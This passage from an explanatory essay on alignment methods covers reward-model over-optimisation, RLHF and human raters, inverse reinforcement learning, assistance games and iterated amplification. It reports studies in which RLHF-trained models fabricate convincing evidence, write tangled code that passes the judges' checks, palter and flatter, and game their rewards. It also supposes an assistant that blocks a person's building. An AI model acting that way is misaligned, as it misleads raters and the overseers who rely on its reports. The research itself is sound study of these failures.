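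They distinguish two causes. Some replies score well partly by luck, so the true gain is smaller than the gain in the proxy score, but under simple assumptions this alone can't make the true score fall. The fall probably comes from replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will keep making its answers longer after the extra length has stopped helping. The summarising experiment shows a similar bias. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

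Larger reward models suffered less from over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the drift penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods well.

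Aouad and colleagues have now added the number of comparisons to the picture. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The formula comes from treating RLHF as a search for the best item in a large collection whose quality follows a bell curve. As the collection grows, the best item improves more and more slowly. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, more optimisation brings no gain and risks over-optimisation, so the developer needs more comparisons to improve further. But going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

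Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth. The square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores for their smallest proxy. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Nobody has tested the formula with human labels, but the result suggests that buying more comparisons of the same kind is an expensive way to make a reward model safe to optimise.

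### What raters believe and what is true

Gao and colleagues' gold model is right by definition, but people can be wrong, and a perfect reward model would reproduce their errors because the reward is based on what they believe. Gao and colleagues mention an early example in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a language model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

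After RLHF, people approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were barely more accurate. With a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, people accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%. For programs, where the reward came from two easy tests chosen to imitate human checking, people accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The models had learned to invent more plausible evidence and to write tangled programs that passed the judges' own tests. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less.

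This looked like strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches deception, but the question-answering half of it is now much weaker. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the original code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

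Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories for both models, a newer language model and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little but still didn't hack the reward. The original effect therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so their work doesn't overturn the result for programs. However, the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

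Wen replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. That is a weak defence of the study as a model of ordinary RLHF, because a developer would normally give the reward model the text. The study better represents tasks beyond human scale, where no change to the code would let the judge take in all the evidence. Being right was a good way to score well when the reward model could read the story, but without the story the score depended only on plausibility.

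Newer work supports the general worry with different evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements) also became more frequent in a test that used a marketplace scenario. The labels themselves can push in this direction. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found human evaluators in an Anthropic dataset were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs.

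Some labels may not record a belief. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in one dataset received ratings across the entire scale. People probably have no real preference between two routine greetings, but will still give a rating if asked. Such random noise mostly slows learning. A consistent taste for flattery is more harmful, because the reward model can learn it and the policy can then exploit it.

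### Fresh labels and better raters

Supporters of RLHF have a good answer to over-optimisation, which is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes. The 2017 experimenters tested this on video games, using a program instead of people to choose the better clip according to the game's real score. When the program made all its comparisons at the start of training, the learner sometimes played Pong in endless identical rallies, neither losing points nor scoring any. Comparisons made throughout training work better because they also cover behaviour the policy develops later.

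Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit. If a developer divides reinforcement learning into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the final true score should rise by

$$b\,d\log k$$

This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from stage to stage, which nobody had checked. The extra score comes from reducing the decline that $b$ measures. Fresh labels don't reduce the loss from noise, and they don't help if the raters make the same mistake every time.

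Better labellers can reduce those mistakes. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had approved summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Researchers can train labellers this way only on tasks where they can recognise a good answer themselves, as they can with summaries.

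### Written feedback from experts

Expert judgement is often available but scarce, and a comparison conveys very little of what an expert knows. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had an expert write detailed critiques as well as scores. A cheaper model learned from these to act as the reward model, and it received new critiques during training. They tested this on short stories and on plans for AI alignment experiments.

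As a benchmark, the researchers trained a policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. They then measured how much of this policy's improvement they could get with methods that needed fewer expert judgements.

| Reward model | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert guidance | 8% | 39% |
| Expert guidance in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
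| Further training on critiques | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Putting the guidance in the prompt helped with stories but not with research plans. Further training worked well in both settings, and the expert's critiques mattered more than the scores. In the story setting, a reward model trained only on the scores was over-optimised within 200 training steps of every update. One trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both.

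The "expert" was a larger AI model, and human critiques might be less consistent and therefore harder to learn from. It was also more capable than the models it was training, an arrangement Ye and Benton chose in order to study experts who can judge the work but don't have time to judge all of it. Their results make RLHF look much more practical for tasks like judging research plans, as long as someone can tell a good plan from a bad one.

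### Is judging still easier than doing?

The AI researcher Jan Leike thinks that people can keep judging systems more capable than themselves if they have help. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. An AI assistant that points out flaws makes evaluation easier still. Pointing out flaws is also easier than doing the original task, so people should find the assistant easier to check. Researchers call the repeated use of this idea *recursive reward modelling*.

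Leike's team at OpenAI tested the first step by training a model to find bugs in code. It caught more of the bugs that people had planted than ordinary ChatGPT did. The team then asked people to judge programs without running them, either alone or with the model's criticisms. People with help were more accurate on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a stronger critic would settle the question.

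Leike was more doubtful about RLHF without such help. In another OpenAI experiment, a small model labelled data and a much larger model learned from the labels. The large model clearly outperformed the small one on several language tasks, but barely outperformed it at predicting which replies people prefer, the task that RLHF depends on. Leike took this as some evidence that human labels alone will stop being enough once models are more capable than their raters, though he noted that people differ from small models in many ways. In 2024 he thought that raters could still usually tell a good chatbot reply from a bad one.

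## The case for inferring the goal behind behaviour

Imitation needs people who can do a task well, and RLHF needs people who can recognise good work. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) could in principle work with people who do neither perfectly. The system watches people act, infers what they are trying to achieve, and pursues that goal with its own abilities. A robot that watched someone stack blocks in three seconds could infer that the person wanted a pile, then build one more slowly. A car that had inferred what its driver cared about could find a better route than the driver and brake sooner.

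Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that maximises it. Ng and Russell (2000) reversed this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by assuming that behaviour was optimal and looking for the reward function it maximised. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes their view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a driver's wish to arrive quickly and safely applies in any city, even where habits suited to familiar roads do not. Researchers also use inverse reinforcement learning to imitate people better, but its main attraction is that it might allow machines to surpass them.

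### Why a reward of zero fits any behaviour

Take a person who moves between a limited number of situations, and write $a_1$ for whatever they choose in each one. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities that action $a$ leads from each situation to each other one, and let $R$ list the reward for being in each situation. If the person keeps to their choices, the total reward they can expect from each situation is $V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$, which rearranges to $V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Ng and Russell proved that the person's choices are optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

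$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\succeq 0$$

This means the person can never expect more reward by switching to another action. If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any behaviour, since someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently.

Many other rewards also fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose among them, preferring small, mostly zero rewards that made the person's choices beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision. Watching the same person in several environments can reduce the ambiguity further, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

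Economists have the same difficulty when they study people's choices. A person who always carries an umbrella may hate getting wet or may overestimate the chance of rain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour doesn't determine someone's rewards, beliefs and patience without further restrictions. Beliefs are easier to work out if the reward is already known. In a sport like tennis, for example, researchers can assume that the server's reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it.

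The usual repair is to assume that people are *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational. They sometimes choose badly, but they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better action. With two options and $\beta=1$, this is the formula RLHF uses for comparisons.

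The assumption makes mistakes informative. If $\beta=1$ and a commuter takes the bus on 90% of days and walks on the other 10%, the reward for taking the bus must be $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$ higher than the reward for walking. A reward of zero for both no longer fits, because it predicts an even split. But the calculation would be wrong if the commuter preferred walking and took the bus out of habit.

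### Assistance games

Even when a robot correctly infers a person's reward function, it should not adopt that function as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning can infer that the person wants coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the robot the fixed goal of serving the human's reward. It also argues that people who know they are being watched shouldn't simply act as if they were alone. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot about coffee. The robot would learn more if the person showed it where the spare beans were, and if it could ask what the steam button does.

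Their formal version, now often called an *assistance game*, has two players, a human $H$ and a robot $R$. A parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$, but both players receive the same reward, and they try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t^H,a_t^R;\theta)\right]$$

The robot starts with a range of possible values for $\theta$ and narrows it down as it watches the human act. Because its reward depends on what the human really wants, it gains nothing by tricking them into approval and has a reason to ask when it is unsure.

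Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example about paperclips and staples to illustrate the value of teaching. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.52$, a slight preference for paperclips. Acting alone, the human would do best to make two paperclips. The robot would then conclude only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, guess a strong preference, and make 90 more paperclips, for a total value of 47.8. If the human instead gives up 0.04 of value by making one of each, the robot infers that they are roughly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

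For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a far larger game, in which a person builds a house in Minecraft from a blueprint that the AI assistant can't see. The assistant must guess the design and help. The game has more than $10^{400}$ possible designs, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players earn a point for each correct block either of them places or removes, and lose a point for each mistake.

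A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program like AlphaZero's uses these predictions to plan.

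| Assistant | Share of house finished | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

These results come from tests with a simulated human, but real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often worked out the pattern and removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which is hard to apply when a person has to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

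To train the assistant, the researchers first needed a model of how people build. A simulated builder based roughly on noisy rationality finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%, and it was very bad at predicting what people would do next. The best models for training assistants combined planning with imitation of five recorded people. The researchers could build and check these models because they had given each person the blueprint and so knew the goal, but nobody has a comparable specification of what a city's residents want from their transport system.

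### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano argued in 2015 that more data would not solve the problem of inferring what a person wants. He made the problem as easy as possible by supposing that a computer has unlimited power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The computer must then find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open.

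The table already predicts everything the person will do, so further observation adds nothing. If a chess player often leaves their queen undefended, the table includes these blunders, and a machine that follows it will blunder just as often. To play better, the machine must treat losing the queen as a mistake and winning as the goal, but the table doesn't label moves as mistakes. Developers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but here that only produces a better copy of the player. Christiano called the model of human error "the main affair" because it determines what the machine will do differently from the person.

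Simple models of human error can go badly wrong because people repeat the same mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. A noisily rational person who cared about the paper would probably have started early, so after six days of delay the standard model assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about it. Even after she finishes, the model's estimate of how much she cares is barely higher than it was at the start. A model that allows for people giving too much weight to the present never assigns such a high probability to this wrong conclusion, because someone who already knew about procrastination built it into the model.

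Long-term goals make it hard even to notice that a model of someone's behaviour is wrong. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes they love boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model based on their actual goal could get every day right, but a few small errors about the plan would make its predictions less accurate than those of the model with the wrong goal.

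Mathematical results on such errors are mixed. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a method that assumes noisy rationality can have many kinds of error in its model of behaviour and still infer a reward that leads to the right actions in the same environment, while a method that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no such error. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured how far the inferred reward could be from the true one, and found that very mild errors in the model could cause very large errors in the reward.

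### Three readings of one policy

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behaviour is not enough to learn both their goal and the model of their errors. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. For any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit.

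Three ways of fitting a policy are especially simple. Each predicts everything Alice does:

| Reading | Alice's planner | Alice's reward | What a machine serving it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | Put off the paper exactly as she does |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | Anything she would not do |
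| Indifferent | Acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

The sensible reading is that Alice wants to finish the paper and is bad at starting. To compare it with the others, Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, written $K$. A program that describes the sensible reading contains a planner and a reward, so it can work out Alice's behaviour by applying one to the other. A few extra lines can then turn that behaviour into the rational reading, by giving a point to whatever she does. The same holds for the other two readings in the table and for any explanation that fits. If $p_\pi$ is the planner that always produces $\pi$, the indifferent reading satisfies

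$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c$$

for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits, where $c$ is the length of the extra lines. So a preference for short programs can never favour the sensible reading by more than this small constant.

The sensible reading also has an opposite that is almost exactly as simple. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

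Alice may want to finish the paper and be slightly bad at it, or she may want to leave it unfinished and be very bad at that. Changing two signs turns one description into the other, so they are about equally simple, and a machine can't use simplicity to decide whether to help or hinder her.

The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which a single character stood for the sensible reading. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proving it, that the sensible reading is considerably more complex than the others, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their case against relying on simplicity doesn't need this claim, because a machine that looks for the simplest reading can't choose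 between equally simple ones.

People infer one another's goals all the time and often agree about them. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. A machine could use these assumptions too, but it can't derive them from behaviour alone.

### Learning biases, asking questions and narrowing the task

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases and goals together with as few assumptions as possible. They simulated people walking around small grids with rewards on a few squares. Some of these people were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to temptation. A neural network learned how they planned, and the system then inferred what they wanted. The researchers scored each inferred reward by how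 much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planning learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planning and rewards learned together, starting from rationality | 86.4% |
| Planning and rewards learned together, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

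The last row shows Mindermann and Armstrong's problem in practice. The system with no starting assumption was the best at predicting behaviour but found almost nothing of value. In new grids with unbiased demonstrators, it predicted 72.4% of their moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started by assuming rationality. As Christiano's argument implies, it predicted better despite having learned much less about what people wanted.

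Shah and colleagues were cautious about their successes. With an unbiased demonstrator, learning from known rewards scored 86.9%, while an exact planning program scored 98.1%, because neural networks plan imprecisely. The researchers concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. That seems too harsh for their data as a whole, because the exact program averaged only 71.9% across all the demonstrators and did very badly with some noisy ones. But the demonstrators were simulated and each used the same planning method in every grid, whereas real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

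A film service may also try to infer someone's taste while that person is still discovering it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that what the service can infer depends on how it assumes people learn. If it assumes only that the viewer's average regret approaches zero, it can identify the best film for them but not how much better it is than the others. If it assumes that they become noisily rational at a known rate, it can also estimate how much they value each film, once it fixes a scale.

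The machine could also ask Alice why she delayed her paper, which seems more useful than watching her for another week. Formally, though, her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and there has to be some reason to treat it as true. People generally know when they have forgotten a password, but they are much worse at noticing their own biases. It is sensible to assume that honest answers are good evidence, but Mindermann and Armstrong say that this kind of assumption has to come from outside the data.

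Experiments can sometimes reveal more than observation. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail at random. Suppose an option succeeds 75% of the time, but the user misreads 20% of all outcomes. They then see it succeed $0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.2=65\%$ of the time. However long an observer watches, if they see only the user's choices, they can't distinguish this user from one who reads every outcome correctly and whose option succeeds 65% of the time.

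Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias dismisses the failures and keeps choosing it, so the observer can tell the two apart. The test can fail if the bias is fixed. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure will react to the forced failures like an unbiased user. The observer must also know roughly what kind of bias to look for, and must harm the user slightly to find it.

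The most practical answer is to restrict inference to narrow tasks, which Christiano accepts for tasks such as driving from one place to another. People do these fairly rationally, so a simple model of their errors is close enough. The same is true of building a house from a blueprint, but probably not of designing a city or running a company, where decisions have consequences far beyond what people can foresee. Narrowing the task makes IRL workable where people are already competent, but it helps little with tasks beyond human scale, where a better signal matters most.

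### Does amplification avoid the problem?

Christiano and colleagues present iterated amplification as a way to avoid these problems. They argue that to use IRL on a task too hard for people, a developer would need a model of human thought good enough to predict what people would prefer if their mental limits were relaxed. The model would be extremely complex, and nobody could confirm it because nobody observes people's true preferences directly. With amplification, the system learns to give the answer that the person reaches with its help, and it never has to decide which of the person's choices were mistakes.

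An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system improves on people by removing what it takes to be their errors, so if it is wrong about those errors, it can pursue the wrong goal very competently. Amplification tries to improve on people by giving them more help. For example, if Alice procrastinates on a paper, a system that can draft each part may help her finish on time without anyone having to explain why she procrastinates.

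But the method keeps any mistakes the person makes with that help. A planner comparing two transit designs might ask about cost and passenger numbers but forget to ask about flooding. Even if the copies answered every question correctly, the planner could still choose a line that floods. The person can also make mistakes when combining the answers, and these can build up. Suppose a planner splits a ten-year project into stages, the stages into tasks and the tasks into jobs. Every job estimate is right, but each time someone adds up the parts, they optimistically take off 10%. After three rounds, the estimate is $10\times0.9^3\approx7.3$ years.

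Extra help can correct some of this. The planner could ask a copy how far similar projects usually overrun, or have several copies look for questions nobody has asked. Enough checking should make random slips rarer, but a bias that affects both the work and the checks will survive, and the system will learn it as if it were part of the correct answer. So amplification avoids modelling human error, but only by relying on people to make few serious errors when they have help.

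Christiano and colleagues' experiments didn't test this, because a hand-coded algorithm took the person's place and split every question correctly. The researchers also trained a second model to predict how the algorithm would split questions and combine answers, so that they could consult the algorithm less often. If a person did this work instead of the algorithm, the second model would learn to predict the person's mistakes too.

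## The case for building the signal by splitting tasks

In an example from Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016), a question-answering system cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person works out the answer by asking the system how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms). The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Together, they have produced a better answer than the system could alone, and the system can now learn from it.

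Christiano suggested that developers could avoid specifying good behaviour by defining a procedure that turns a system into a somewhat better one, then applying that procedure again to the result.

### The algorithm

Christiano and colleagues start with a person $H$ and a model $X$ that answers at random. They write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the two working together. Given a question $Q$, the person thinks of a subquestion $Q_1$ that would help and gets an answer $A_1$ from $X$. After a fixed number $k$ of subquestions, the person gives a final answer $A$. The computer keeps a record of the whole exchange:

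$$\tau=(Q,Q_1,A_1,\ldots,Q_k,A_k,A)$$

A second model, $H'$, stands in for the person most of the time. It needs far less data than $X$ because it only has to choose subquestions and combine answers. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The person answers a sample of questions with help from $X$, and the computer records every decision they make.
2. $H'$ trains on these records to predict the person's subquestions and final answers.
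3. $H'$ takes the person's place and answers many more questions with help from $X$.
4. $X$ trains on the questions and answers that $H'$ produced, learning to give each answer directly.

In the last process, training looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q\sim\mathcal{D},\;A\sim\text{Amplify}^{H'}(\bar{X})}\left[\log X(A\mid Q)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the mix of training questions, and $\bar{X}$ is an average of recent versions of $X$. Using this average made training more stable in early experiments. The method is behavioural cloning, except that the demonstrator includes copies of the learner. As $X$ improves, so does the demonstrator, which gives $X$ something new to learn. AlphaGo Zero improved at Go through a similar loop, but its better moves came from a search aimed at winning the game. In iterated amplification, the only guide is how the person splits questions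 and combines answers.

### Thirteen moves

One task in the 2018 experiments involved permutations, which are rules for rearranging a set of items. Suppose there are eight numbered seats, and whoever sits in seat 1 moves to seat 4, then to 7, 2, 8, 5, 3, 6 and back to 1. The problem is to find where someone who starts in seat 1 ends up after 13 moves.

Write $\sigma(x)$ for the seat that comes after $x$, and $\sigma^k(x)$ for the seat $k$ moves later. Since 13 is 6 + 6 + 1,

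$$\sigma^{13}(1)=\sigma\big(\sigma^6(\sigma^6(1))\big)$$

To find where 13 moves from seat 1 lead, the person first asks $X$ where six moves from seat 1 lead, and $X$ answers seat 3. They then ask the same about seat 3, and $X$ answers seat 8. Where the last move leads is a *primitive question*, which the person can answer by looking up a single fact, and the answer is seat 5. $X$ then trains to answer "seat 5" to the 13-move question.

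At the start of training, $X$ answers at random and can't help with any number of moves. But the person can work out two or three moves by looking up each one, so those answers are right from the beginning and $X$ learns to copy them. With help from $X$, the person can then answer questions about 4 to 7 moves. Once $X$ has learned those, the person can answer questions about 8 to 15 moves, then 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63.

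The researchers also made the permutations larger as training went on. They started with 8 items and increased the number, up to 64, whenever $X$ matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from $H'$ and $X$, so this schedule didn't need an answer key.

Each training example contains only one split. The person doesn't break six moves into two lots of three, because $X$ has already learned to answer questions about six moves. Splitting every question all the way down would quickly become impractical. With ten subquestions at each of five levels, one question would lead to 100,000 at the bottom.

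The finished model doesn't have to reason in parts either, because the splits are used only to produce training data. In the seat example, everyone is back where they started after eight moves, so 13 moves lead to the same seat as five. A model that learned this shortcut could ignore the two groups of six. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But it also means that someone who reads the splits doesn't necessarily learn how the model reaches its answers.

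### Results on five tasks

The researchers tested the method on five tasks with known solutions, using a coded procedure in place of the person.

| Task | What $X$ must find | How the procedure splits it | Calls to the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | The item reached after up to 63 moves | Two equal groups of moves, plus one if the number is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined by two others | Find the values of the other two, then look up the result | 6,000 |
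| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all strings that fit a pattern such as 0??1?? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group of connected points that a point belongs to | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

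A subquestion can be as hard as the original. To find the first point on the way from $x$ to $y$, the shortest-path procedure queries $X$ with that same question. It gets a second suggestion by querying $X$ again or by picking a random neighbour of $x$. If both suggestions are next to $x$, the procedure queries $X$ for their distances to $y$ and keeps the closer one. $X$'s suggestions are poor at first, but the better of two is still an improvement, so $X$ can learn from it.

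On all five tasks, $X$ performed about as well as a model trained by supervised learning on the true answers, though it sometimes needed modestly more training steps. OpenAI explained that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it. Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question. To produce one answer, it ran both $X$ and $H'$ between 3 and 10 times. $X$ then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as training on them.

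Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure. $X$ still had to train on a huge number of answers, but the two models generated them, so amplification needed far less outside help. Christiano and colleagues expect a similar reduction on realistic tasks, because splitting a question with help from $X$ is easier than answering it alone. They also expect that imitating a real person's splits would take much more data, and perhaps a high-quality language model. Such models were scarce in 2018 but are now common, so this requirement is much less of an obstacle.

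The researchers listed several things that their experiments left open:

- **Splitting by people.** The experiments say nothing about whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier splits they would make.
- **Tasks without an answer key.** All five tasks had answers that a program could compute, which made the results easy to check but sets them apart from the tasks the method is meant for.
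- **Reinforcement learning.** $X$ learned by copying answers. For many important uses, the researchers expected to fit a reward function to the amplified system's judgements and train $X$ to maximise it.
- **The choice of questions.** $X$ has to practise the subquestions as well as the questions that people care about. A suitable mix was easy to write down for these tasks, but in a realistic setting the designer would have to construct one.

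OpenAI described iterated amplification as "in its very early stages." It left real people out of the first experiments to keep them simpler, and planned to include people later.

### Composed labels in current models

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, tested a closely related method on modern language models. For example, to find the year in which the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, the model first answers who issued it (King George III), then when he died (1820). It then trains to answer "1820" to the original question without the intermediate step.

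The researchers did this with models of three sizes, and all three got better at answering such questions directly. Models that trained on their own direct answers made little progress. Training on two- and three-step questions also improved performance on four-step questions. In a separate experiment, a small model that could add numbers of three to seven digits learned to add much longer numbers, using a training schedule that went up to 23 digits.

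Shin and colleagues also give a condition under which composed answers are more accurate than direct ones. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the model gets at least one part wrong, and $\xi$ the probability that correct parts still combine into a wrong answer. If $\rho_{\text{direct}}$ is the model's error rate when it answers the whole question directly, composed answers are more accurate whenever

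$$\epsilon+\xi<\rho_{\text{direct}}$$

For example, if a question has three parts and the model gets each wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong, $\epsilon$, is at most 15%. If combining correct parts fails 2% of the time, composed answers are wrong at most 17% of the time. They are worth learning from if the model's direct answers are wrong more often than that. In the first round of training, only 45% of the smallest language model's composed answers were correct, and it still improved, though less than the larger models.

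Better answers to subtasks don't help if the rule for combining them is wrong. In the addition experiment, the rule joined the sums of separate blocks of digits. For 1160 + 2245, the model adds 11 + 22 to get 33 and 60 + 45 to get 105. Joining these gives 33105, but the correct sum is 3405. Training on such mistakes made the model worse after some initial progress. When the researchers removed problems with a carry between blocks, the model improved steadily and could solve problems of the kind they had removed.

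It was less successful at finding the longest run of a repeated symbol. The rule split a string in two, found the longest run in each half, and took the longer one. If the halves are 01111 and 11200, the whole string contains six 1s in a row, but the rule gives four. The researchers again removed the wrong answers, but this time the model didn't learn to handle the missing cases. Its accuracy fell almost to zero when a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either half.

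These results are good evidence that a model can learn from composed answers and then answer questions without splitting them. But the researchers supplied the splits and the rules for combining the parts, so they didn't test whether a person or a model could find them. They could also recognise a bad rule because every question had a correct answer that didn't depend on the rule. A planner combining judgements about a transit system would have no such answer to check against.

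### A target without a written reward

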